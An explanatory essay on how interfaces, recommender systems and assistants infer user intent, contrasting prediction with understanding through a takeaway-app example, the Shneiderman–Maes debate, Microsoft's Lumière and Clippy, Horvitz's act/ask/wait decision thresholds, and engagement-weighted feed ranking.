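# Predicting What Users Want and Understanding Them: Interfaces, Recommender Systems and AI Assistants

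## What is the difference between predicting what users want and understanding them?

Much everyday software acts on an estimate of what its user wants. A phone keyboard suggests the next word, and a video service chooses what plays next. Researchers call this estimation *intent inference*, which means working out a person's goal from what the person does, says or has done before. The estimates are often very good, but computer scientists, economists and philosophers disagree about whether predicting people well enough amounts to understanding them. Some think it does, while others think prediction is the wrong goal.

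Suppose a woman orders a takeaway every Friday at about seven, nearly always pad thai from the same restaurant. The delivery company has two years of her orders on file, and its app starts to fill her basket before she opens it, so she needs only one tap to pay. Designers call this anticipatory design. In *Why Anticipatory Design Isn't Working For Businesses*, Cerejo compares it to a waiter who has noticed that a guest always starts with sparkling water.

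The company's file on her, together with anything the software computes from it, is a *user model*, the information a system holds about a user and uses to predict or adapt to them. The part of the app that picks a few dishes out of thousands is a *recommender system*. An *assistant*, such as ChatGPT, takes requests in ordinary language. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as email, files or a browser. If the app also chose, ordered and paid by itself, it would be close to being an agent.

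Her *goal* on a Friday is the result she wants, dinner without cooking. Her *need* is whatever makes that result worth having, perhaps an hour's rest at the end of the week. Software can help a user reach a goal without meeting the need behind it. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who has ChatGPT complete the homework but needs to learn the subject.

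A *preference* is a ranking of options. Economists infer a *revealed preference* from a person's choices. If she buys pad thai, they conclude that she prefers it to anything else she could have bought for the same money. A *stated preference* is what she says she prefers when asked, and a *reflective preference* is what she would endorse after informed thought. These three can differ. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), users asked for truthfulness more than for anything else but sometimes picked the answers with more errors. *Welfare* is how well her life actually goes, which she can misjudge even after careful thought.

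Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, put the gap between choice and reflective preference into a formula. Let $X$ stand for a person's tastes and circumstances, $D(X)$ for the choice she makes, and $D^*(X)$ for the choice she would make if she had all the information within reach, understood it and thought it through. The difference is her error:

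$$\varepsilon(X) = D(X) - D^*(X)$$

Anyone who treats purchases as proof of what people want is assuming that $\varepsilon$ is zero or close to it. A standard recommender system relies on a slightly weaker assumption, that the errors average out to zero once the software accounts for the user and the item. Under that assumption, a forecast of $D$ is also an estimate of $D^*$. But if a user orders more takeaways month after month than she would on reflection, the errors don't average out, and more data improves the forecast of $D$ without reducing the gap between $D$ and $D^*$.

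In that case her orders are a poor *proxy*, meaning a measurable quantity that designers optimise in place of the thing they care about. (Recommender systems usually use engagement, such as clicks and watch time.) A proxy can work for years and fail once a system starts to optimise it. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) describes an imaginary "smart pantry" that restocks itself according to what its owner eats. The owner cannot resist Doritos, so he has always bought them in small bags. The pantry detects that the Doritos are disappearing and orders large bags, then more of them, and he ends up eating far more than he wants to. What he ate used to be a fair guide to what he wanted because he controlled what was in the house, and it stopped being one when the pantry took over the buying. The takeaway app can weaken its own evidence in the same way. An order was decent evidence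 that she wanted the dish while she had to look for it herself, but it becomes weaker evidence as the app makes ordering easier.

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what the people it serves want or would endorse. The difference between wanting and endorsing matters, but much of the research overlooks it. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites a review by Smart and colleagues of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Of those papers, 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a proxy for values.

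### Five Fridays

On an ordinary Friday, nobody could tell whether an app understands this woman or only predicts what she wants. The difference shows when something in her life or in the app has changed.

Suppose a customer has decided to cut down on takeaways but has not told her delivery app. Most weeks she gives in, so the app still predicts her orders accurately. But when it fills her basket in advance, it works against her decision.

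On another Friday she has not decided what she wants, and there may not yet be a preference for the app to guess. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values. She is tired, her sister is coming, and she would like something lighter than last week. She would have made up her mind from these reasons in a few minutes, but the app offers her a basket first. She will probably accept it, and the company will count that as a correct prediction.

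Then she develops a peanut allergy. The app is now wrong to predict pad thai, but its confidence is still high because two years of orders all support that prediction. A friend who had heard about the allergy even once would not suggest the dish again. Cerejo describes a similar problem with a real product, Digit, which automatically moved users' money into savings based on their spending, without adequately accounting for their finances at the time. The unexpected withdrawals angered users, especially those living pay cheque to pay cheque.

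The basket can also cause the order it predicts. She opens the app to chase a refund, sees dinner already in the basket and buys it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that if alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, it cannot distinguish a system that respects those preferences from one that shapes what people come to want. The company's usual accuracy figures don't show whether the basket is causing her orders. To find out, the company could leave the basket empty on some randomly chosen Fridays and count how often she orders anyway.

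Or one restaurant pays the company a higher commission, so her basket starts to come from there. This time the user model may predict very well what she would like best and how much worse a meal she will put up with. Knowing more about her would only help the company make the substitution more smoothly.

### Four tests

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) calls understanding a "protean concept", which philosophers apply both to the natural world and to other people. Whether a machine could have an inner experience of understanding someone is a separate question, and the takeaway case does not depend on the answer. It is more useful to define understanding by what it lets a system do. A system understands its user to the extent that its help stays right when circumstances change, it tracks the user's reasons, it can tell when it is unsure, and the user would endorse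 its help on reflection.

Suppose a user who orders pad thai on Fridays develops a peanut allergy. A system that has learned only the correlation between Fridays and pad thai will wrongly predict that she'll order it again. A system that models the dish as containing peanuts, and peanuts as making her ill, can predict that she'll stop. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves a general version of this result, that any agent that can solve a decision task robustly must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data, whatever its architecture and training.

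A description of a user can be correct without giving the user's reasons. Zhao and colleagues require an insight about a user to be both accurate and deep, meaning that it explains why the person does something. "Amy uses Overleaf to write her paper" is accurate but explains nothing. Their system groups scattered observations of a person's computer use, infers a motive from each group, and then repeats the step on the motives. On a scale from −3 to 3, raters gave its insights an average of 1.17 for depth, compared with −0.37 for an existing method of user modelling. The existing method averaged higher for accuracy, 1.72 against 1.30, though the researchers regard accuracy as intact. In a further trial with 12 people, an agent guided by these insights proposed actions that addressed the participants' needs significantly better and were just as immediately useful. The trial was small, but the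 results suggest that software can infer some of a person's reasons from behaviour, perhaps with a small loss of accuracy.

A system that confidently predicts what a user will do may still be uncertain about what she wants. An app may be 95% sure that she will order tonight but have no evidence on whether she would rather not, because a confidence score computed from past orders measures only how likely she is to order. An app that accounted for this uncertainty would leave the basket empty or ask her. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) adds that the user's own gaps in knowledge should limit what a system does unasked.

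Endorsement on reflection is the hardest of the four to check, because people rarely reflect on their choices. Ludwig and colleagues suggest measuring it indirectly, by giving a small random sample of users further information or framing the choice differently, and seeing whether they change their minds. A decision that stays the same is more likely to be a considered one. They call the measure imperfect, and one problem is that a stubborn habit would also stay the same.

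### Whether prediction could be enough

Some people hold that a system able to predict this woman through every such change would fully understand her. The best-known argument for this view comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes an "intentional strategy" for predicting behaviour, in which we treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett argues that having beliefs is nothing more than behaving in ways that this strategy reliably predicts in many cases. If Dennett is right, an app that predicted her in this way would not be missing some hidden fact about her mind.

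For Dennett, accurate prediction is not always enough. He imagines Martians who forecast human affairs particle by particle and foresee every finger movement of a stockbroker phoning in an order for 500 shares. If they do not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, they have missed a real pattern. Similarly, the app's predictions have to cover hypothetical Fridays, such as one when the restaurant was shut or the basket was empty.

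There is some evidence that the pursuit of accuracy pushes systems this way. *Knowing me, knowing you*, a discussion of theory of mind in AI (the capacity to attribute mental states to others), cites work in which models that jumped from observed cues to mental states by pattern recognition predicted people less well than models that reasoned about those states. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, have a theorem. They take an agent in an environment with finitely many states, set it goals of up to $n$ steps, and assume that it succeeds at least $(1-\delta)$ times as often as the best possible agent would. From the agent's choices alone they can recover the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error no larger than

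$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof uses either-or goals. The option the agent chooses indicates which one it is more likely to complete, and enough of these choices make it possible to estimate the probability accurately. An agent that can manage longer goals must have a better model of its surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents that see only part of their environment. But Richens and colleagues also show that no such model can be recovered from an agent concerned only with the immediate next step. An app built to get a tap tonight is close to that agent, while an assistant that helped the same woman with her money, health and evenings for a year would not be. Even then, the theorem guarantees only a model of which actions lead to which outcomes, not of which outcomes she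 would be glad of.

Accuracy on a single task is an even weaker guarantee of understanding. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions well, even in solar systems new to it. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the forces on a planet, which should be easy for a model that has learned Newton's mechanics. Its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which also differed between slices of the data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the set-up. They gave the network continuous coordinates, instead of dividing each axis into 7,000 unrelated bins as Vafa and colleagues had, and added noise to the training histories. Given a long stretch of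 past positions, the network fitted ellipses, as Kepler had. When they limited the input to the immediate past, it came to represent Newton's forces. Training on prediction can therefore yield the underlying mechanism, given the right design, although users, unlike planets, can regret what they do.

The other camp starts from the fact that people can regret what they choose. Kleinberg et al. compare behavioural data to sonar. A submarine commander receives only the times that sound takes to come back, and needs the physics of sound in water to turn them into distances. A crew that only got better at predicting the next return time would know no more about what was around the submarine. Orders and clicks are like those return times, and what is missing is the psychology to explain how habit, fatigue and weak self-control lead people to act against what they want. Kleinberg et al. use the term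 "inversion" for inferring mental states from behaviour, and argue that more data alone will not make it possible. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, likewise describe modern algorithms as sophisticated and accurate, and attribute the failure to the biased behaviour that the algorithms learn from.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that makes the gap between predicting and understanding look wider. A record of someone's choices fits the explanation that she pursues what she wants and the explanation that she wants the opposite and reliably gets it wrong equally well. Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the absurd one, so something other than behaviour has to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would hold general-purpose assistants to a standard of what a good assistant does, agreed on by the people affected,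 rather than to the aim of matching preferences.

A defender of prediction can answer much of this by pointing out that the woman's regret on Saturday morning is also behaviour, as is what she would tell a friend who asked about all those takeaways. A system that predicted these as well as it predicted her taps could pass all four tests, and it would then be hard to say what it lacks. Critics reply that somebody still has to decide whether the app should act on the predicted tap or the predicted regret, and that predictions alone can't settle this. The defender answers that the woman's own considered judgment settles it, and that the system can predict that judgment too.

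## How does an interface infer a user's goal, and when should it act on the guess?

In 1997 the computer scientists Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory held two public debates on whether software should guess what users want. Shneiderman thought that users should control their software directly, while Maes thought that they should hand part of their work to "software agents", programs that learn a person's habits and interests and act on them unprompted. Excerpts from both debates appeared as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997).

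### Control or delegation

Shneiderman coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which the user points at visible objects, sees the effect at once and can reverse it. One of his examples was FilmFinder, which plots 1,500 films as coloured dots by year and popularity. The user drags a slider to rule out long films or presses a button to see only dramas. The display changes within a tenth of a second, and the program doesn't try to predict what she would like to watch.

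He argued that a good display lets people notice things that no programmer could have told an agent to look for. His group had plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by how many days they waited for a decision on their treatment. Some odd lines of dots looked like a bug in the program. When the researchers clicked on them, they found young people whom police in one county had brought in on the same day for possessing narcotics.

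In *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, Shneiderman argued that guessing also causes problems for users even when the guesses are mostly right. A user whose software changes unexpectedly has to stop and work out what happened, and may then worry about the next change. Asking her permission first is of limited help, because the question interrupts her too. Shneiderman was most concerned about responsibility. He complained that advocates of agents seldom discussed who is responsible for an agent's failures, and that their designs rarely let users monitor what the agent was doing.

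Maes replied that direct manipulation suited the computers of twenty years earlier, when every file was where its owner had put it. By 1997 people were using computers to reach the web, which changed constantly and couldn't be laid out on one display. Many users had no training, and they had more to keep track of each year. Maes argued that people with too much to do delegate. Even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she said, she would rather leave the details to a mechanic who did a reasonable job. In *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), she predicted that agents would give almost anyone the kind of support staff that only a privileged few had.

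Her own agents differed in how much they had to guess. Letizia watched which web pages a user visited, picked out common keywords, and looked ahead through the links for similar pages. Kasbah sold second-hand goods, and a student could tell it to ask $12 for a U2 album, accept no less than $9, and take up to two months to sell it. Kasbah didn't have to infer the goal, because the seller had stated it along with the limits. Shneiderman's doubts about reading people's intentions therefore apply to Letizia but hardly to Kasbah, while his question about responsibility applies to both.

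Maes conceded that an agent never replaces a good interface, and that users must be able to understand the agent and bypass it. She had chosen tasks in which mistakes do little harm, such as suggesting a web page, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that always did the right thing. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" on adaptive software. He pointed out that drivers don't mind a car engine adjusting itself to temperature and fuel mixture, because the pedal does the same thing every time. He would accept clever algorithms under the surface if the part the user touches stayed predictable.

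That did not settle when software should act on its own, or on what evidence. Microsoft released a kind of answer in January 1997, the month of the first debate.

### From mouse clicks to a guess

Eric Horvitz and his colleagues at Microsoft Research started a project called Lumière in 1993 to build software that could watch someone use a program, infer what she was trying to do, and judge whether to offer help. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) defines a user's needs narrowly, as information or automated actions that would save her time or effort in reaching a goal, and its model does not cover why she has that goal.

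The team first tested whether people could do this job. Volunteers with varying skill in Excel, Microsoft's spreadsheet program, worked through a set of tasks. The researchers told them that an experimental help system would track their work and sometimes offer advice on a second monitor. In fact, an Excel expert in a soundproofed room typed the advice. The expert could see a copy of the volunteer's screen but did not know the tasks. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz study.

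The experts could work out what people were trying to do, but they found it hard and were usually unsure. Sometimes they were confused for a while and then suddenly understood. Their mistakes also did more damage than one might expect, because the volunteers read the advice carefully and often took it seriously, even though they knew the system was experimental. When the advice was wrong, many of them got distracted and began trying out the feature it described. The expert saw this, concluded that the guess had been right, and sent more advice along the same lines.

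The takeaway app with the full basket has the same problem, since its prediction helps produce the order that seems to confirm it. In the Excel study, though, the observer was a human expert with nothing to sell. Better inference would have led to fewer wrong guesses, but an observer who treats compliance as proof that a guess was right will still miss the wrong ones that remain. With practice the experts became more cautious. They gave less advice, broke it into small steps, and began to write "if you are trying to do x, then...", which gives the user a chance to notice a wrong guess. Horvitz and colleagues do not report how often the false confirmations happened.

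The team also used the study to identify signs that a user may need help: searching through several menus, dwelling on one object, stopping suddenly after a burst of activity, undoing what they have just done, or taking a long route to something that has a shortcut.

Software has to derive these clues from *raw events*, such as a mouse click or the opening of a dialog box. The ordinary version of Excel did not pass on these events, so the Excel team had to build a special version that did. The researchers then wrote a small language for combining raw events into *modelled events* that indicate something about the user. Its building blocks included how often an event occurs within a given time, whether several events occur in a given order, and whether the user has done nothing for a given number of seconds. An engineer could use these to define "menu surfing" or a pause after scrolling. The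 software could also adjust its time scale to each user's working speed, since a pause that is long for one person is normal for another.

The modelled events fed a *Bayesian network*. This is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table for each variable that gives its probability for every state of the variables pointing to it. In Lumière the arrows ran from things that the software could not see, such as whether the user would welcome help, to things it could, such as a pause. Experts supplied the probabilities from their own judgment. Bayes' rule then lets the software reason backwards, from the pause to the wish for help. If $H$ means that the user would welcome help and $E$ is the evidence, then

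$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

Suppose a user would welcome help at 10% of moments, and she pauses at 60% of those moments and at 20% of the others. A pause is then three times as likely when she wants help, so it raises the odds that she wants help from 1:9 to 1:3, a probability of 25%. If she has also just searched through several menus, which is five times as likely when she wants help, the odds rise to 5:3, or about 63%.

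This sum treats the two clues as independent, while a network can also allow for other causes. Users may pause because they are stuck or because something unrelated has distracted them. Lumière's model included both causes, as well as the user's expertise and the difficulty of the task. It also gave older evidence less weight, so a menu search counted for less with each action that followed.

The prototype for Excel covered about 40 problems and continually updated the probability that the user had each one. If she typed a question, it made a second estimate from her words, using a vocabulary of about 600, and combined the two. It also calculated the probability that she would like help at that moment. When that probability passed a threshold she had set, a small window opened with the advice most likely to be relevant. In one demonstration, the window appeared after a user had searched several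 menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and paused.

Users could change the threshold with a slider that ran from "bother me less" to "bother me more", which Horvitz, in *Lumiere Project*, calls a "volume control". The help window did not take over the keyboard, and if the user ignored it, it showed a brief apology and closed. The software would not offer help again until its estimate of the most likely problems had changed. Much of this would have met Shneiderman's demand for user control. But Horvitz and colleagues give no figures for how often the prototype guessed correctly, so the design, though admirable, is hard to assess.

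### What Microsoft shipped

The Office Assistant arrived with Office 97. Its default character was an animated paperclip officially named Clippit, though nearly everyone called it Clippy. The Assistant drew on the Lumière prototype but left out much of it.

| | Lumière prototype for Excel | Office Assistant in Office 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Goals covered | About 40 problems in one program | Up to thousands in each program |
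| Knowledge of the user's skill | A profile that lasts between sessions | None |
| Evidence from actions | Patterns of events over time | A few simple, recent actions |
| Typed questions | Combined with recent actions | Handled separately |
| Unrequested help | Appears when a probability passes the user's threshold | Simple rules trigger tips |

The Bayesian part ran only when the user asked for help. In an example from Microsoft's *More about learning from the past*, if someone chose Print, cancelled, chose Print again and then clicked on the character, it would suggest help with printing. For typed questions, the software relied on keywords and their associated probabilities. When Salon (1997) reported on the Assistant, Horvitz played down its intelligence. A separate set of fixed rules made the character appear with tips. Horvitz writes that the researchers heard about this plan beforehand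 and worried that the tips would distract people.

One of these interruptions became a national joke. When a user opened a new document in Word, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return, the paperclip appeared with a message that she seemed to be writing a letter. Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office at the time, calls this "really *the* mistake" in his memoir *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown*. Users who accepted the offer of help got a complicated series of forms and never used most of the options.

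Someone who types "Dear" and a name is very probably writing a letter, so the fixed rule usually guessed the goal correctly. But most adults can write a letter without help, and the rule didn't consider whether the user wanted any. Lumière's prototype had calculated that separately from the user's goal.

People at Microsoft disagreed about whose fault this was. According to The Economist's *Son of paperclip* (2001), Horvitz had written a Bayesian procedure for deciding when the paperclip should appear. Microsoft judged it too cautious and replaced it with a cruder one so that the paperclip would appear more often. Horvitz had wondered ever since whether he should have fought harder. The interview hurt Sinofsky, who thought the Assistant was as much the researchers' work as the Office team's. In his account, the inference wasn't good enough, because Office had too many commands and too many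 moments when the software might step in.

Each man had a reason to prefer his own version, but the accounts are compatible, and together they show that Clippy was a poor test of Lumière. Microsoft never released the part of Lumière that decided when to interrupt, so customers' anger at Clippy is not evidence against that part. We also don't know whether including it would have made Clippy succeed. A model that handled 40 problems in Excel might have failed with thousands across Word, Excel and PowerPoint, as Sinofsky suggests, and nobody published a comparison.

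Some of the hostility had little to do with inference. In his Stanford thesis, *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, Swartz found that how people see such a helper is affected by the labels they attach to it, its appearance and its manners, such as whether it tells jokes. The Office team also had the character deliver routine messages, such as asking whether to save a file, so people who never wanted its help saw it anyway. According to Sinofsky, early tests had drawn more praise than most people would now believe. But a laboratory session can't show how people will feel about the character after seeing it many times.

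Another possibility is that people dislike any software that interrupts them, however good its advice. Xiao, Catrambone and Stasko tested this in *Be Quiet?* with 49 students and an unfamiliar text editor that had no menus and no mouse. Some students had a printed manual. Others could ask questions aloud to an animated face on the screen, and in a third of the conditions the face also volunteered advice. A hidden experimenter controlled the face and could suggest each command only once, and only if the student was doing something the slow way or the next step was obvious.

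The volunteered advice had no detectable effect on speed. Students who received it took 874 seconds on average, compared with 869 for those whose face only answered questions and 805 for those with the manual. Differences of this size could easily arise by chance. Students with either kind of face felt strongly that its help was valuable, so people can accept an animated helper that interrupts, at least when its advice is good and it seldom repeats itself. However, these students were all beginners with the editor, and the most hostile early reactions to the Office Assistant came from technical users.

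In *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Agent Competence on User Performance* (Xiao, Stasko and Catrambone, 2004), the same researchers deliberately made the helper worse and had 51 students rate the usefulness of its answers on a seven-point scale. A competent helper scored 6.4. One that answered half of all questions wrongly scored 4.6, while one that answered correctly but made irrelevant suggestions half the time scored 6.2. Irrelevant suggestions evidently did little to lower the students' opinion of correct answers, although this rating did not cover the suggestions themselves.

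### When to act, ask or wait

Horvitz set out a general approach in 1999. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz argues that designers need not choose between Shneiderman's side and Maes's. A *mixed-initiative interface* is one in which either the user or the system may take the next step. His twelve principles for building one amount to the following advice:

1. Automate only where this has real value over doing the job by hand.
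2. Allow for uncertainty about the user's goals.
3. Take the user's attention into account when timing help.
4. Choose actions by weighing their costs, benefits and uncertainties.
5. Ask the user about important uncertainties, but count the cost of bothering her.
6. Let her start or stop the service directly.
7. Keep wrong guesses cheap, for example by letting an offer time out.
8. Do less when the system is less sure, but do it correctly.
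9. Make it easy for the user to refine the result.
10. Behave as politely as people would expect of a helpful assistant.
11. Remember recent interactions, so that the user can refer back to them.
12. Keep learning about the user by observing her.

Xiao and colleagues pointed out in 2004 that these rested on intuition and that nobody had validated them by experiment. But the advice to weigh benefits and drawbacks is based on ordinary decision theory. Suppose the system has inferred a probability $p$ that the user has some goal, such as scheduling a meeting. It can act, ask her or wait, and she either has the goal or doesn't, so there are six possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each a *utility*, a number between 0 and 1 for how good it is for the user. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

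| | She has the goal | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Wait | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Acting is best if she has the goal and worst if she doesn't. Asking is never the best choice in hindsight, but never a bad one. The expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

$$EU(\text{act}) = 1.0\,p + 0.2\,(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.8p$$

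$$EU(\text{ask}) = 0.8\,p + 0.7\,(1-p) = 0.7 + 0.1p$$

$$EU(\text{wait}) = 0.3\,p + 0.9\,(1-p) = 0.9 - 0.6p$$

The system should make whichever choice scores highest. Suppose at first that it cannot ask. Acting and waiting are equally good when $0.2 + 0.8p = 0.9 - 0.6p$, which gives $p = 0.50$. It should act above that and wait below it. In general, if $C$ is what the user loses when the system acts wrongly instead of waiting, and $B$ is what she gains when it acts rightly instead of waiting, the threshold is

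$$p^* = \frac{C}{C+B}$$

Here $C = 0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$ and $B = 1.0 - 0.3 = 0.7$, so the two errors are equally serious and the threshold is 50%. If a wrong action does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the system needs to be at least 80% sure before it acts.

If the system can also ask, there are two thresholds instead of one. Asking beats waiting once $0.7 + 0.1p$ exceeds $0.9 - 0.6p$, which happens above $p = 0.29$. Acting beats asking only above $p = 0.71$. So a system that is 60% sure should ask the user, though it should act if it cannot ask. If each question bothered her enough to lower the value of asking by another 0.15, the range in which asking is best would shrink to nothing, and the system would return to the single threshold of 0.50.

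The thresholds change with the user's situation. When she is concentrating on something else, an unwanted action does more harm. If its utility drops from 0.2 to 0, the system should act only when the probability that she has the goal is above 78%. When she is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm. If the utility of waiting when she has the goal drops from 0.3 to 0, asking becomes worthwhile at a probability of 20% instead of 29%. On a large screen, a window opened by mistake is less of a nuisance because it covers less of what she is doing, so the threshold for acting is lower.

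Concentration can also make questions more annoying, which, oddly, can lead the system to act sooner, because asking becomes a worse way to avoid a mistake. Suppose that an unwanted action scores 0, as before, and that an unwanted question now scores 0.4 instead of 0.7. The system should then wait until it is 50% sure, ask until it is 67% sure, and act above that. The arithmetic is correct, but a user who is trying to concentrate may not welcome the earlier action.

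### LookOut

Horvitz tried these ideas in LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email and calendar software, Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to see her calendar or arrange a meeting. Depending on how that probability compared with the two thresholds, it did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or looked for a date and time in the text and filled in a draft appointment for her to correct. It could interpret "tomorrow" in a message from yesterday as today. If LookOut did nothing when she wanted help, she could start it by clicking an icon.

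LookOut estimated the probability with a support vector machine, a standard method for classifying texts. Horvitz trained the first version on about 1,000 messages, half of which were about scheduling. In an inbox where only one message in twenty is about scheduling, a classifier trained on that even mix will greatly overestimate the probability unless someone corrects for the difference. Without that correction, a message scored at 75% would have only about a 14% chance of being about scheduling, and with the utilities above, LookOut would act when it should wait. LookOut kept learning from each user's own mail, which could reduce the error over time.

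Horvitz also found that an offer of help could come too early. He recorded how long several users spent on a message before they opened the calendar themselves. The delay followed an S-shaped curve with a range of a few seconds. As messages got longer, it rose slowly at first, then steeply, and then levelled off. LookOut used this curve to decide how long to wait before offering help. A user could instead fix the delay or have LookOut learn her own timing. To learn it, LookOut stored only the cases in which she had called up the service herself. This kept its own prompts out of the data, a precaution that would also have helped the hidden experts in the Excel study.

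If LookOut asked a question and the user didn't reply, it withdrew. It waited longer when it had estimated a higher probability that the user wanted the service. In one mode it listened through a microphone and extended the wait if the user said "hmmm." Researchers are still studying when an assistant should interrupt, now with far more capable software.

The principle of doing less but doing it correctly covers cases in which LookOut understood only part of a message. If someone writes "let's get together later next week", LookOut can't tell which day the sender means, so any appointment it created would probably be wrong, and the user would have to find it and delete it. Instead it opens the calendar at the right week and leaves the rest to the user. The gain from a right guess is smaller, but a wrong guess does almost no harm, so the system can help at lower confidence.

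This may be the paper's most useful idea, because it does not depend on the exact numbers. A designer who does not know whether the threshold should be 0.6 or 0.8 can still replace an action that is hard to undo with one the user can ignore.

### Where the goals and utilities come from

Horvitz's rule depends on a list of goals the user might have and on the right utilities, but it doesn't supply either.

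LookOut's list of possible goals has one entry, using the calendar. If a user opens an email about a funeral on Thursday at two, LookOut might well infer from the date, time and place that she wants to schedule it. But she may be wondering what to write to the family, or whether she can face going. LookOut can assign a low probability to scheduling, but it cannot represent what she is thinking about instead.

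Having to list a user's possible goals in advance is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Zhao and colleagues built a system that infers motives from computer use and writes its own descriptions of them, so nobody has to list them beforehand. Other researchers train models to ask users about goals the models can't guess. But a longer or more flexible list still doesn't determine how good it would be to act on each goal.

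An assistant that does a student's homework may be 99% sure that she wants an essay written, even though she needs to learn the subject. If writing it scores 1.0 when she has that goal, the rule is to write it. If someone who cares about her education lowers that score to 0.2, the assistant's forecast of what she wants stays the same, but writing the essay now has an expected utility of 0.2 at every probability, while waiting never falls below 0.3. The assistant should then never write the essay, and should ask her when the probability that she wants it written is above 29%.

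Companies can also set the utility values so that the system acts on weaker guesses. According to The Economist, Microsoft judged the cautious timing unsatisfactory because it wanted the paperclip to be more prominent. In Horvitz's terms, a company that sees some benefit in an unwanted appearance might score it at 0.6 instead of 0.2. The system would then act when the probability that the user wanted help reached 33%, rather than 71%. It would still maximise expected utility, but that utility would no longer be the user's.

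LookOut comes with default utilities, and users can change them or set the two thresholds directly. Users should make that choice, but few know what an unwanted calendar window is worth to them on a scale from 0 to 1. A slider for the threshold is easier to use, but it still expresses a trade-off, whether or not the user realises it. If the software can only act or wait, a user who sets the threshold at 80% is treating a wrong action as four times as bad as a right one is good. A single slider also applies the same trade-off to a trivial tip and to advice that would save her an afternoon.

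Horvitz's later work tried to estimate some of these harms automatically. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* describes a system called Priorities, which weighs how much an email would disrupt someone against how much harm a delay in seeing it would do. The system learned from how its users handled their mail, treating messages they answered immediately as important and messages they deleted unopened as unimportant. If someone deletes her bank's warnings unread because they frighten her, the system will wrongly treat them as unimportant.

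## Does what people do show what they want?

Horvitz's Priorities system estimated how important an email was from what the user had done with earlier ones. Recommender systems make the same kind of estimate at a large scale. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. A typical user gets about 400 videos a day in her feed and watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds. Each time she watches or skips one, the platform gains evidence about what to show her next.

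### From clicks to a ranking

When she swipes for more, the software first narrows billions of videos down to several million candidates. It holds a numerical summary of her tastes, computed from her past viewing. From this summary, the features of each video and circumstances such as the time of day, it predicts how long she would watch and how likely she would be to like or share the video. It then combines the predictions into one score:

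$$\text{score} = w_1 \hat{y}_1 + w_2 \hat{y}_2 + \dots + w_n \hat{y}_n$$

Each $\hat{y}$ is a predicted action, such as a like, and each $w$ is the weight the company gives that action. The 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos go to her phone.

The company chooses the weights to suit its business goals, and the weights can affect the ranking as much as the predictions do. In code that Twitter, now X, published in 2023, a predicted reply counts for up to 27 times as much as a predicted like, according to *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.2% chance of replying to it. She has a 4% chance of liking an angry political post and a 1% chance of replying to it. With weights of 1 for a like and 27 for a reply, the photo scores 0.10 + 0.054 = 0.154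 and the political post scores 0.04 + 0.27 = 0.31. The political post ranks above the photo, although she is less than half as likely to like it.

A company that ranks posts by engagement relies on the revealed-preference assumption that people click on, watch and reply to what they want to see. The engagement score doesn't measure whether a user will be glad to have seen a post.

The assumption has worked well commercially. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) estimated what personalisation adds at Netflix, where five of the six researchers worked. They modelled two million users' daily choices among about 7,000 titles, including the choice to watch nothing, and assumed that recommending a title adds to its appeal. They then simulated cruder recommenders.

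| Replacement for Netflix's current recommender | Estimated change in engagement |
|---|---|
| The type of algorithm Netflix used ten years earlier | −4% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% |
| Random titles | −16% |

To check the model, the researchers randomly varied how often Netflix recommended different categories. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with what viewers did.

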